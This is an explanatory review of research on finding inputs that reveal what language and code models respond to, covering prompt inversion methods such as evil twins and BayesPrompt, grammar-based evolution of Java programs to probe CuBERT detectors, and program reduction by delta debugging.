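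Images are harder to match. An editing model that removes grass may also change the light, the shadows or the shape of the mower. Li and colleagues use two sets of images that deliberately vary everything except the property being tested. This guards against conclusions that hold for only one picture, but pictures of classrooms also tend to contain desks, blackboards and children. A difference between the sets could come from any of these, and only closer edits could separate their effects.

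Matched pairs can be useful even when they are unusual, as with "cup of coffee" and "cup of poison". But that comparison only helps someone who already suspects that the phrase "cup of" is a trigger. A gradient search can suggest candidate triggers, as it did with "i.e." and "for example", and a language model can then write ordinary sentences with and without each one.

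## Recovering a known question: does a fluent prompt match the original?

Feature studies rarely have a known correct input to check their results against, but a related task does. A researcher gives a language model a question, records the answer, and then searches, without using the question, for a prompt that produces the same answer. The researcher can then compare that prompt with the original question.

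The target here is the model's output rather than an internal feature, so the results apply to features only by analogy. Many internal mechanisms can produce the same output, and a feature has no single original input. Its closest equivalent to the original question is the range of natural inputs that usually activate it.

### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 instructions from a public dataset and had the chat model Vicuna-7B write 100 answers to each. They then used GCG, the token-swapping search, to find another prompt that made those answers likely. To measure how well a prompt p reproduces the effect of the original p*, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of

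log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p)

over answers d that the model writes in response to p*. The original scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

For "Describe the star formation process.", the search found `Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect`, which scored 4.4. GPT-4 read the same answers and suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which scored 16.3. A typical answer was therefore about 80 times less likely under the garbled prompt than under the original, and about 12 million times less likely under GPT-4's paraphrase. Small differences in style add up over a long answer.

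GCG worked best when it started from GPT-4's suggestion, and the resulting prompt beat that suggestion on 92% of the instructions. Melamed and colleagues call these optimized prompts evil twins, and the prompts also work on other models. When GPT-4 graded the responses to the 100 garbled prompts, 75 of Gemini Pro's responses received the top mark, compared with 71 of Vicuna-7B's own.

However, the original instructions beat the optimised prompts in at least 99% of comparisons. A perfect search would have found a prompt at least as good as the original, so the optimised prompts are gibberish partly because GCG got stuck.

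When the researchers added a fluency term to the search, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens, but prompts found without it came closer to the original's effect on 70% of instructions. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) describe the prompts from this experiment as fluent but lacking similarity with the true question. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the 2023 experiment measured similarity of effect, not wording. Some of the "fluent" prompts were also hardly fluent. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the search returned `createdhöokercussionгда when atomic weapons född used`, which keeps most of the original's words and scored an excellent 0.7.

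### Which tokens matter

The apparent junk surrounding a few relevant words in an evil twin seems to affect the model's output. Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word and were surprised to find that this usually changed the output more for the twins than for the original prompts.

Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, found a more mixed picture. They searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B continue with exactly the same words as a passage from Wikipedia did, and analysed 208 of them. They could shorten 73% of these prompts without changing the continuation, by an average of 2.6 tokens. They then tried 10,000 common tokens as replacements for each remaining token. The tokens fell into three rough groups:

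- The last token was almost impossible to remove or replace. It usually formed a natural word sequence with the start of the continuation.
- Keywords had few working substitutes, and these tended to be related in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran".
- Fillers had many unrelated substitutes, but deleting them changed the continuation.

For some prompts, edits even changed the model's output in sensible ways. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled string changed the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada".

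Rakotonirina and colleagues could also delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation. This test is lenient, because a deletion can change the model's probabilities considerably without changing the most probable token at any step. Still, the result suggests that fillers occur in ordinary text as well as optimised text.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, examined the internals of 17 open models and a small model they trained on children's stories. Optimised prompts used rarer tokens than natural ones. In both kinds of prompt, the most influential token was most often punctuation. A simple classifier using only a few of the model's activations could distinguish optimised prompts from their natural counterparts with high accuracy, although the two produced similar outputs.

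The researchers also converted each layer's activations into next-word predictions. In chat models, the predictions for a prompt and its twin were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged again in the last few. In the vision experiments, synthetic images likewise resembled photographs only in the later layers.

### Why the search returns nonsense

Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that the usual search asks the wrong question. It looks for the question q that makes the answer a most probable, which means maximizing P(a|q). Someone trying to recover the real question wants to know which question is most probable given the answer. By Bayes' rule, this is

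P(q|a) = P(a|q) P(q) / P(a)

P(a) is the same for every question, so

P(q|a) ∝ P(a|q) P(q)

P(q) is the probability that a language model assigns to the question's text. Taking logarithms gives the general objective with λ = 1, log P(a|q) + log P(q), plus a constant.

Suppose a real question has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ as text and gives the answer a probability of 0.2. A garbled string has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ as text and gives the answer a probability of 0.9. The garbled string ranks higher on the answer's probability alone, but multiplying by P(q), the prompt's probability as text, makes the real question about 10³⁴ times more probable.

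Garbled strings also vastly outnumber fluent ones. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ ten-token strings, nearly all of them nonsense. If only one in 10⁴⁰ made the answer more probable than the real question does, there would still be about 100 billion such strings.

The formula also suggests a weight for the fluency term. With n independent answers to the same question, the log-posterior is the sum of log P(aᵢ|q) over the answers, plus log P(q). Dividing by n gives the average of log P(aᵢ|q) plus (1/n) log P(q). The evil twins experiment used 100 answers, which would give a weight of 0.01, but Melamed and colleagues used 0.05 for their main comparison. This may be one reason their fluency term moved prompts away from the original prompt's effect.

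### Sampling questions with small edits

*BayesPrompt* samples questions from P(q|a) rather than searching for the single most probable one. It uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which repeatedly proposes a small change to the current question and accepts it or keeps the old version. Of the proposals, 60% replace one or two tokens, 20% insert a token and 20% delete one. New tokens come either from the ordinary language model, which predicts them from the words to the left, or from a reversed model, which predicts them from the words to the right and the answer.

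If Q(q′|q) is the probability of proposing q′ from q, the algorithm accepts the change with probability

min(1, [P(a|q′) P(q′) Q(q|q′)] / [P(a|q) P(q) Q(q′|q)])

The Q terms correct for edits that are easier to propose than to undo. If the ordinary model proposes a single replacement, they cancel the new and old tokens' own probabilities. This leaves the factor by which the answer's probability changes, multiplied by the factor by which the probability of the words after the edit changes. A replacement that doubles the answer's probability but makes the later words 100 times less probable has a 2% chance of acceptance. The sampler therefore occasionally accepts a worse question, which lets it move away from one that no single edit would improve.

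The algorithm eventually visits each question in proportion to P(q|a), but this could take far too long if it starts from a random string. Nando Tezoh and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on question-answer pairs with the token order reversed. Given a reversed answer, this model generates a question from last word to first, and the sampler starts from that draft.

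The sampler accepted only about 2% of its proposals. The researchers interpret this as a sign that it starts among probable questions and makes precise local changes. It could equally mean that the sampler barely moves, in which case much of the result comes from the reversed model. The comparison with other methods does not include the reversed model's drafts on their own.

### Results on 371 questions

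The test used 371 question-answer pairs from a public collection of short factual questions. One rival method, PEZ, adjusts embeddings by gradient descent and repeatedly moves them to the nearest real tokens. An AI judge chose the most plausible question for each answer from the first four methods in the table.

| Method | Starting point | Probability of the answer, compared with the true question | Fluency, compared with the true question | Judge's choice |
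|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayesPrompt | reversed model | slightly lower | closest | 329 |
| GCG | random | much higher | far lower | 13 |
| GCG with P(q) | random | similar | far lower | 6 |
| PEZ | random | similar | far lower | 23 |
| GCG with P(q) | reversed model | lower | fairly close | not judged |

The result for plain GCG supports the argument from Bayes' rule, since its nonsense prompts made the answers more probable than the true questions did. Even with P(q) added, GCG still returned strings such as `pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel` from a random start. When it started from the reversed model's draft, its results were broadly comparable to the sampler's. A good starting point therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice between sampling and maximizing. The judge overwhelmingly preferred BayesPrompt, but in that comparison only BayesPrompt had a good starting point.

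None of these measures compares the recovered question with the true one. The judge rated how naturally a question would lead to the answer, and a separate score covered grammar. The published examples suggest that the resemblance is often weak:

| True question | BayesPrompt's question |
|---|---|
| who has the maximum number of wimbledon singles title | who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page |
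| who is the youngest formula 1 world champion | what is the most racing drivers worldwide today |
| when did texas become a part of the us | when did the t book first be around |
| where does metal gear solid 3 take place | what of what world was set in what show? |

The first two keep the subject but lose what was being asked, and the last two keep little more than the type of question. Many of the prompts also fail to recover the answer. The paper lists an answer beside each prompt, apparently the one the model gave, and for BayesPrompt it matches the target in only two of the 13 examples in the paper's main sets. These examples may not be typical, and a model this small may often fail on the true question too. But they show that a prompt can score well on fluency, and give the answer a probability close to what the true question gives it, without being a good reconstruction.

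### When the answer does not determine the question

Some of these failures are unavoidable. Two of the true questions, one about the youngest Formula 1 champion and the other about the winner of the 2018 French Grand Prix, have the same listed answer, Sebastian Vettel. The distribution P(q|a) is therefore identical in the two cases, and no method that uses only the answer can determine which question to return.

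Longer answers contain more clues. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a reversed model on text generated by the chat model Qwen3-0.6B, fine-tuned it on 400 real prompts, and had it reconstruct 100 others from full responses. Unlike *BayesPrompt*, they measured similarity to the true prompt:

| Method | Exact-match score | Prompt similarity in meaning | Response similarity in meaning |
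|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed model (PTP) | 64.8 | 86.1 | 88.1 |
| Best version of an earlier trained method | 25.4 | 89.4 | 86.2 |
| Evolutionary search with a language model | 0.6 | 65.3 | 88.8 |

The exact-match score probably counts matching tokens rather than whole prompts, because it is higher than the paper's token-overlap score, and a whole-prompt score could not be. The evolutionary search recovered almost none of the original wording and much less of the meaning than PTP did, yet its prompts produced responses about as similar to the original responses as PTP's did. A similar response is therefore poor evidence that a method has found the original prompt.

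Recovery also improves when the target is more detailed. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Morris, 2025) used the model's probabilities for every possible next token over several steps, and in one case raised exact recovery from 17% to 60%. A single feature's activation is one number, which is much less information than a full response or these probabilities.

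### One best question or a range

Suppose that, given an answer, one question about tennis has a probability of 5%, and 95 differently worded questions about charity work have a probability of 1% each. A perfect maximizing search always returns the tennis question, while a perfect sampler returns a question about charity work 95% of the time. The most probable single question can therefore be about a different topic from the one the person probably asked about.

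If a feature has several triggers, as BERT's neuron 221 does, samples could show more than one of them, though the proportions would depend on how heavily the researcher weighted activation.

Suhail and colleagues sampled seven possible prompts for a response about learning competitors' prices. One was the original, "How to reach out to competitors to find their pricing strategies?", and others asked about marketing or about competitors' strengths and weaknesses. Someone without the original could not have picked it out, but could have seen from the range of prompts that pricing and competitors were well supported as topics and that the exact request was uncertain.

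*BayesPrompt* does not fully use this advantage, because it keeps only the last question from each run. Nando Tezoh and colleagues say they know of no earlier work that treats finding a prompt as a sampling problem, but *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) did so a month earlier, with the same kind of posterior and acceptance rule. *BayesPO* also reports only one prompt per run, the most probable one visited. In 2016, *Plug & Play Generative Networks* did something similar for images, adding random noise to each step of a guided search to produce varied samples.

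Samples can also agree on a wrong answer. Zhou and Ou asked their sampler to fill in the line before "I lower my head and think of home" in a famous poem by Li Bai. A single run started from the poem's first line, which was the wrong answer, and never moved away from it. They then ran nine linked chains that exchanged candidates, some of which accepted bad changes more readily, and recovered the correct line, "I raise my head and gaze at the bright moon". Every sample from the single run would have given the same wrong line, so agreement between samples means little unless they come from runs with different starting points.

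## Evolving grammatical programs to activate concepts in CuBERT

The prompt searches could try any string of tokens, because a language model can process any string. Programs are harder to edit this freely, because a change such as replacing `while` with `+` usually leaves code that doesn't parse. A model's response to broken code may not reflect how it processes working code.

Grammar-constrained search avoids this problem by choosing among grammar rules instead of tokens. Ferretti and Saletta (2022), in *Do Neural Transformers Learn Human-Defined Concepts?*, used this approach to study CuBERT, a version of BERT that Google trained on source code. They evolved Java methods (functions) to strengthen or weaken the model's internal signal for a concept, such as a cast that converts a value to an integer. They then checked how the model classified the evolved methods.

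### Programs as lists of choices

A context-free grammar consists of terminals, which are the symbols that can appear in a finished program, nonterminals, which are placeholders, and rules for replacing the placeholders. One placeholder is the starting point. "Context-free" means that a rule can replace a placeholder wherever it occurs, whatever surrounds it. This small grammar generates arithmetic expressions:

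| Placeholder | Option 0 | Option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| expr | var | expr op expr |
| var | x | y |
| op | + | − |

Because an expr can contain further exprs, the expressions can be of any length.

Grammatical evolution represents a program as a list of whole numbers that record which options to take. In the standard version, which *Automatic Design of Semantic Similarity Ensembles Using Grammatical Evolution* (2023) sets out formally, the next number always applies to the next placeholder. The search divides that number by the number of available options, and the remainder selects the option. With two options, even numbers select option 0 and odd numbers select option 1, so the list 7, 4, 2, 6, 10, 3 produces x + y.

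In the PhD thesis *Artificial Intelligence for Program Comprehension*, Saletta explains two weaknesses of this scheme. Many lists produce the same program, and a small change to a list can transform the program completely. In the example, changing the 7 to 9 has no effect, since both are odd. Changing it to 8 shrinks the expression to x, because the 8 selects var, the 4 selects x, and the other four numbers go unused. These weaknesses make it hard for a search to improve a program gradually.

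The CuBERT experiments therefore used a variant called dynamic structured grammatical evolution, which keeps a separate list for each placeholder. With the lists expr [1, 0, 0], var [0, 1] and op [0], decoding goes as follows:

| Number used | Expression so far |
|---|---|
| (start) | expr |
| expr: 1 | expr op expr |
| expr: 0 | var op expr |
| var: 0 | x op expr |
| op: 0 | x + expr |
| expr: 0 | x + var |
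| var: 1 | x + y |

Setting op to [1] changes only the operator, giving x − y. A mutation always replaces a number with another valid option, so the new program follows the grammar. If the new option contains placeholders, the algorithm fills them at random. For instance, changing the last number for expr from 0 to 1 replaces the final y with a longer expression, which might give x + y − x.

Crossover creates a child from two parents by taking each placeholder's whole list from one parent or the other. If the parents are x + y and y − y, a child with the first parent's var list and the second parent's op list is x − y.

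The search starts with a random population of programs and gives each one a score, called its fitness. It favours high-scoring programs as parents, creates a new generation by crossover and mutation, and repeats the process. A few of the best programs usually pass to the next generation unchanged.

### A concept as a direction in activation space

Ferretti and Saletta fine-tuned CuBERT to produce two vulnerability detectors, one for code that may divide by zero and the other for code that may request an excessive amount of memory. They trained both on Java methods from the Juliet Test Suite, a US National Security Agency collection of programs with known flaws.

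They then chose four concepts:

- a cast to integer
- at least 12 square brackets, which indicate frequent access to arrays
- a cyclomatic complexity above 10, which roughly means many branches, loops and conditions
- a "many-to-many" relationship, meaning that the method takes an array as input and returns an array

They expected casts and brackets to matter for finding the vulnerabilities, and complexity and the many-to-many relationship not to.

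For each concept, they collected methods with and without it, ran them through a detector and recorded the activations in one layer. A CuBERT layer has 1,024 neurons, each with an output at all 512 token positions, which makes 524,288 numbers per method. A linear classifier then learned weights w and an offset b so that

d = w · a + b

is positive for activations a from methods with the concept and negative for the others. The value d is proportional to the distance from the classifier's boundary. It is therefore the strength of a direction in activation space plus a constant, and a search can maximize it like any other feature.

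The classifiers were about 91% accurate for complexity in every layer, and about 80% to 90% accurate for casts, depending on the layer. When Ferretti and Saletta assigned the labels at random, accuracy stayed near 50%. This control matters because a linear classifier with half a million inputs can separate 2,000 training examples almost regardless of their labels. The 50% accuracy implies that the classifiers were tested on methods they had not trained on, and that their success on the real concepts is not just a result of having so many inputs.

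The control doesn't show what the classifiers detect, though. Methods with many branches tend to be long, and a classifier that receives each token position separately could predict complexity well by detecting length. Casts may also appear alongside other things in the Juliet programs, just as grass appears alongside lawn mowers. A search that maximizes d could then produce long methods, or methods with whatever accompanies casts. Ferretti and Saletta report the values of d for their evolved methods, but not how many of the high-scoring ones contained a cast or twelve brackets, which a short script could count.

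### The detectors' accuracy on evolved methods

For each concept, the search used the layer with the most accurate classifier. It evolved a population of 200 methods for 12 generations, producing about 2,200 different programs per run, far fewer candidates than EPO originally tried. The published charts show d on a scale from about −1 to 1. Classifiers of this type normally scale d so that the training examples nearest the boundary score −1 and 1. The evolved methods' signals were therefore probably no stronger than those of ordinary inputs, unlike the signals of many feature visualizations.

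In some runs, Ferretti and Saletta used a simplified Java grammar, maximized d, and treated the resulting methods as safe. In other runs, they used a grammar with extra rules that forced vulnerable code into every method, minimized d, and treated the resulting methods as vulnerable. They divided each run's programs into the half with higher values of d (strong signal) and the half with lower values (weak signal). The table shows each detector's accuracy on the two halves.

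| Detector and assumed label | Cast: strong / weak | Brackets: strong / weak | Complexity: strong / weak | Many-to-many: strong / weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, vulnerable | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Memory, safe | 100% / 80% | 90% / 80% | 90% / 80% | 50% / 70% |
| Division by zero, vulnerable | 20% / about 0% | 20% / about 0% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 10% |
| Division by zero, safe | 30% / 60% | 40% / 60% | 70% / 70% | 20% / 50% |

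The memory detector detected essentially all the forced flaws and correctly classified most of the other methods, except those with a strong many-to-many signal. The division detector did badly, although both detectors had been highly accurate on Juliet. Ferretti and Saletta conclude that three of the concepts make the division detector more likely to classify a method as vulnerable, and that complexity has no effect.

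The pattern for the division detector is easier to see in the share of methods it called vulnerable, which is its accuracy for the vulnerable group and one minus its accuracy for the safe group:

| Concept | No forced flaw, strong signal | No forced flaw, weak signal | Forced flaw, strong signal | Forced flaw, weak signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cast | 70% | 40% | 20% | about 0% |
| Brackets | 60% | 40% | 20% | about 0% |
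| Many-to-many | 80% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Complexity | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The detector was less likely to flag methods with a forced division by zero than methods without one, except in the complexity runs, where the forced flaw made no difference. One explanation is that the detector's output depends mostly on the concepts rather than on the forced flaw. The runs without a forced flaw maximized d and the others minimized it, so methods further to the right should generally have weaker signals, though the ranges overlap. For casts, brackets and the many-to-many relationship, the share of methods flagged falls steadily from left to right. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because there was only one run per setting and the figures are rounded to the nearest 10%.

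Ferretti and Saletta also tried a simpler measure that doesn't require evolved programs. They took 100 vulnerable Juliet methods that a detector had classified correctly and counted how many had a positive d for each concept.

| Concept | Memory detector | Division detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cast | 100% | 95% |
| Brackets | 74% | 84% |
| Complexity | 58% | 82% |
| Many-to-many | 26% | 15% |
| Random labels | 49% | 51% |

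They conclude from this that a cast has a much stronger positive effect on the detectors' decisions than the many-to-many relationship does. But the measure shows only how often a concept's signal accompanies a vulnerability. If most of the vulnerable methods in Juliet contain casts, casts will score highly even if the detector doesn't use them.

The evolved methods suggest a different ranking from the simple measure. The many-to-many relationship came last in that measure, but both detectors most often wrongly flagged the methods evolved to have a strong many-to-many signal. Casts came first, but the memory detector flagged almost none of the methods with a strong cast signal and about 20% of those with a weak one. Because the search deliberately changed the signal, the evolved methods are better evidence than the simple measure of what drives the detectors, though they are worse evidence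 of what the detectors do on ordinary code.

### The concept or the strangeness of the code

A detector trained on Juliet may also fail on the evolved methods because they look nothing like Juliet. Comparing the two halves of a run partly controls for this, since both come from the same grammar and the same search. If the detector failed only because the methods were unfamiliar, and both halves were equally unfamiliar, its accuracy should be about the same on both. The division detector's accuracy differed by up to 30 percentage points between the halves.

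But the halves probably aren't equally strange. In a maximizing run, methods with higher values of d will tend to come from later generations, so they may be longer or more repetitive, particularly when the search rewards brackets or branches. The methods also share ancestors, so 2,200 of them provide much less evidence than 2,200 independent methods would.

A better control would repeat the search with a classifier trained on random labels as the fitness function. Any difference between the halves would then come from the search. Ferretti and Saletta trained such classifiers but report detection results only for the four real concepts. Another useful check would be to add or remove a cast in real methods, producing matched pairs like those that language models can write.

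The search also did not always produce the intended "weak" signal. When it tried to remove the cast signal from methods with the memory flaw, d never became negative. Every vulnerable Juliet method in the memory detector's sample also had a positive d for casts, so the forced code may itself produce the cast signal.

The labels are also uncertain. Ferretti and Saletta call the evolved methods "syntactically correct but semantically meaningless" and say they may not compile or run. They assume that a method without forced vulnerable code is safe. But a method that can't run can't divide by zero, whether or not it contains a forced flaw. The labels therefore reflect which lines the grammar inserted rather than what the program would do, so some of the detector's apparent errors may not be errors.

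The same researchers had avoided this problem in 2021. Saletta explains that they evolved snippets of C code and inserted them into existing functions without changing what the functions did. Each function's original label therefore still applied, and most of the surrounding code was still natural.

### Which parts of a program change the output

Saletta and Ferretti avoided labels in a companion study of Python code, *A Grammar-based Evolutionary Approach for Assessing Deep Neural Source Code Classifiers* (2022). They used three versions of CuBERT that Google had fine-tuned to detect a wrongly used variable, a wrong operator, or operands in the wrong order (such as b − a instead of a − b). They measured fitness by the classifier's output probability rather than by an internal feature.

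The tiny grammar allowed functions with two parameters, `if` and `while` statements, assignments, and arithmetic on whole numbers. Populations of 50 programs evolved for 50 generations, with ten runs for each goal. The goals were classifier outputs near 0, near 1, and near 0.5, where the classifier switches from one answer to the other. The search always found programs that met them, though outputs near 0.5 generally took the longest.

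Saletta and Ferretti then took the programs with outputs near 0.5 and changed only certain kinds of symbol. In one experiment, they gave each variable name a 50% chance of changing, which moved the variable-misuse classifier's output by 0.445 on average. The largest possible change from that starting point was about 0.5, so changing the names nearly always produced a confident answer either way.

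In another experiment, the search moved the output toward 0 or 1 in up to five steps, changing at most one symbol of each permitted kind per step. The table gives the average change in output.

| Symbol changed | Variable misuse | Swapped operands | Wrong operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable name | 0.352 | 0.225 | 0.085 |
| Operand (a variable or a number) | 0.273 | 0.173 | 0.052 |
| Comparison, such as < | 0.223 | 0.020 | 0.202 |
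| Arithmetic operator | 0.214 | 0.125 | 0.062 |
| Whole number | 0.148 | 0.032 | 0.084 |

Variable names had the largest effect on the variable-misuse and swapped-operand classifiers. The wrong-operator classifier was most sensitive to comparisons, which surprised Saletta and Ferretti because they had expected arithmetic operators to matter more. They suggest that the training may have been biased. A simpler explanation may be that a comparison such as x < y also uses a binary operator. According to Saletta, the training errors for this task came from replacing an operator with another of a compatible type, so the sensitivity is reasonable if these included comparisons. Arithmetic operators also affected this classifier when many symbols could change at once, moving its output by 0.259, compared with 0.146 for variable names.

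Saletta and Ferretti say that changing whole numbers mostly did not affect the classifications, and it shouldn't. This claim fits the swapped-operand classifier better than the variable-misuse classifier, whose output changed by 0.148 even though a number can't be a misused variable.

In one example, three single-symbol edits reduced the classifier's output from about 0.48 to about 0.002. The original function set `w=2`, `z=3` and `x=z-y`, and the edits turned the last line into `y=z+x`. Neither version returns anything or uses `w`, so it is unclear whether either contains a mistake. These sensitivities also come from programs that the search had placed at the classifier's switching point, so an ordinary function with an output far from 0.5 may respond much less to the same edits.

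### What a grammar secures

An evolved program can follow Python's grammar and still make no sense. One of the evolved functions contains a loop that runs only `while y!=y`, which is never true of a whole number, and puts further loops after a `return` statement, where they can't run. A mutated version begins with `div_=rem_+6` before `rem_` has a value. The grammar allows this because its context-free rules fill each placeholder without regard to the others, but whether a variable has a value or a line can ever run depends on the rest of the program.

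As a hard constraint, this kind of grammar doesn't prefer one valid program to another. Giving each rule a probability, estimated from real code, would add a preference. The log-probability of a program would then be the sum of the log-probabilities of the rules used to build it. If real expressions chose a single variable 70% of the time and a longer expression 30% of the time, and each variable and each operator were equally likely, x + y would have a probability of

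0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.018

and longer expressions would usually have lower ones. This would discourage pointless nesting, but it would not stop the search from using `rem_` before giving it a value. A language model for code could judge such dependencies better, at the cost of bringing in its own preferences, as image generators do.

A simplified grammar also limits what a search can discover. Ferretti and Saletta chose their four concepts in advance, so they could design a grammar in which all four could appear. This is harder for an unlabelled neuron, because nobody knows beforehand which constructs it responds to. If it responds to comments or text strings, a search using a grammar with only whole numbers and loops will never show this, and the best program it finds may suggest a different construct. A full grammar of Java would include the missing constructs but make the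 search much larger.

### Later studies of code models

No later study seems to evolve programs from a grammar to activate a model's internal features. Searches for test inputs have mostly modified existing programs or text instead. *CoCoFuzzing* (2021), which predates the CuBERT experiments, starts from real programs, tries several kinds of edit and looks for the version that activates the most new neurons. It aims to test as much of the model as possible, not to explain a particular neuron. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same general idea to language models, using edited versions of existing text.

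*Searching for Quality* (Applis, Marang and Panichella, 2023) used a genetic search to change the output of the model Code2Vec with as few edits to existing Java code as possible. In the same amount of time, the genetic search lowered one measure of the model's performance by 10%, compared with 3% for random edits. Starting from real code keeps the result closer to the natural distribution, much as accentuating a photograph does for images.

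Researchers who study the neurons themselves now mostly run models on existing code. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, used GitHub files in 11 programming languages and English text from Wikipedia. They measured how often each neuron was active on each language and looked for neurons active mainly on one or two. They struggled to find neurons specific to languages such as C# and Java, which the models represent much like several other languages. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for SAE latents related to code correctness and found some that reliably predict incorrect code.

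Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, argue that activation alone is a poor guide to which neurons matter for a language. They scored a neuron n on a language L by

average over code in L of |activation of n| × |gradient of the loss with respect to that activation|

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the code, so a neuron scores highly only if it is active and small changes to its activation would affect the predictions. A neuron counted as specific to a language only if its score for that language was at least 1.5 times its score for any other.

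In Llama 3.1 8B, this identified 315 neurons for Go. Switching them off reduced the share of Go problems the model solved within three attempts from 34.8% to 4.3%, while switching off 315 random neurons reduced it only to 32.9%. Performance on Java did not change, and performance on Python fell by about two percentage points. Yin and colleagues also tried the method Kargaran and colleagues had used. Switching off the C++ neurons it found lowered the model's C++ score by 3.6%, compared with 85.9% for the neurons found by the new score. The comparison favours the new score because the test measures neurons' effect on the output, and the new score selects neurons partly for that effect. A neuron could respond only to C++ and still have little effect on the output.

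These results show which language a neuron matters for, but not what it responds to in that language. Go files share keywords, library names, layout and ways of handling errors, so it is hard to tell from ordinary Go code which of these features a neuron responds to. Yin and colleagues also warn that a neuron may have several unrelated functions. Constructed programs could help separate these features, for example by combining Go's syntax with names typical of Python.

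Yin and colleagues constructed some inputs of this kind to study whole layers. They replaced the variable names in existing functions with random strings of two to seven characters, ran each function's tests, and kept only the functions that still passed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for the original and renamed versions were most similar in layers 8 to 15. They kept the names short to avoid unusual patterns, but random strings are unusual names at any length. Unlike the evolved methods, these programs are known to run and to do the same thing as the original code.

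## Shrinking programs with and without a grammar

Unlike the CuBERT searches, which built programs from scratch, program reduction starts with a real program and deletes parts of it for as long as a model's prediction stays the same. Researchers treat what remains as the evidence that the model used. Because reduction preserves a prediction rather than maximizing an internal feature, it can't show what any particular neuron responds to. However, researchers have run reduction with and without a grammar on the same models and task, a comparison that nobody seems to have made for evolved programs.

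### Delta debugging

Most of these studies use delta debugging, an algorithm that Zeller and Hildebrandt developed to simplify inputs that crash software. A long web page that crashes a browser may contain only one tag that matters, and the algorithm finds it by deleting other parts of the page and checking that the browser still crashes. To study a model, researchers instead check that the model still makes the same prediction.

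The algorithm first tests each half of the program alone. If neither half preserves the prediction, it tests each quarter alone, and then the program with each quarter removed. Whenever a smaller version preserves the prediction, the search continues from that version. If none does, the algorithm cuts the program into finer pieces, down to single tokens. Suppose a program has eight tokens and the prediction depends on the third and the eighth. Neither half contains both, so the algorithm tries quarters. It can then delete tokens 1 and 2, then 5 and 6, and finally 4 and 7 one at a time.

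The result is 1-minimal, meaning that deleting any one remaining token would break the condition. A smaller program may still exist if reaching it requires deleting several tokens at once. This often happens with brackets, because if the code has to parse, neither bracket of a pair can be deleted without the other.

### Method names and misused variables

In *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program Simplification*, Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021) applied delta debugging to four models. Code2Vec and Code2Seq predict the name of a Java method from its body. Both use the program's syntax tree, so they need code that parses. The other two, a recurrent network and a transformer, detect a misused variable in a Python function and accept any sequence of tokens. The table gives averages per program.

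| Model | Candidates tried | Candidates that parsed | Candidates that kept the prediction | Removable tokens deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2Vec | 351 | 37 | 34 | 62% |
| Code2Seq | 355 | 38 | 34 | 61% |
| Recurrent network | 237 | not required | 31 | 94% |
| Transformer | 241 | not required | 30 | 89% |

For method names, about nine in ten candidates failed to parse, and about nine in ten of those that parsed kept the prediction. Deletions therefore failed far more often because the result didn't parse than because the prediction changed.

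Rabin and colleagues conclude that up to 90% of the tokens can be removed while predictions and confidence remain "almost unchanged". That figure applies only to the variable-misuse models and excludes variable names, which the search had to keep because the model's output points to them. For the models that predict method names, the average reduction was just over 60%.

The claim about confidence also needs qualifying, because confidence can change sharply during the search while the prediction stays the same. In one example, Code2Vec correctly named an Android method `onCreate`, and the search reduced its code to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. The model's confidence started at 1.0, fell to 0.46 partway through, rose to 0.86 after further deletions and ended at 0.79. *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code* (Rabin, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) measured such swings in seven models.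 Depending on the model, 46% to 96% of programs had at least one step that moved the confidence by 10 percentage points or more without changing the prediction. The two variable-misuse models, the source of the 90% figure, were at the top of that range.

### Deleting along the syntax tree

Rabin's *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* and *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models* by Rabin, Hussain and Alipour, both from 2022, report the same comparison between delta debugging and a reducer called Perses. Perses parses the program into a tree and deletes a branch only if the program remains grammatical without it. If the model's prediction changes, Perses restores the branch and tries another. It goes over the tree repeatedly, because one deletion can make another possible, and stops when it can delete nothing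 more.

The tests used Code2Vec and Code2Seq on 350 Java methods, including 50 that were about 100 lines long. The last two rows of the table come from a separate set of methods that each have one of ten common names, such as `main` and `equals`.

| | Delta debugging | Perses |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that parse | about 10% | 100% |
| Steps to the final program | about 20 (over 50 for long methods) | about 5 |
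| Time for a long method | about 17 minutes | about 8 minutes |
| Different tokens left, added up over ten method names | 324 | 238 |
| Tokens left in at least half of the programs with a given name | 52 | 47 |

Perses also deleted about 20% more tokens on average, and about 30% more in long methods. Its advantage in time is less certain because the reported times exclude reloading the model, which Perses had to do at every step.

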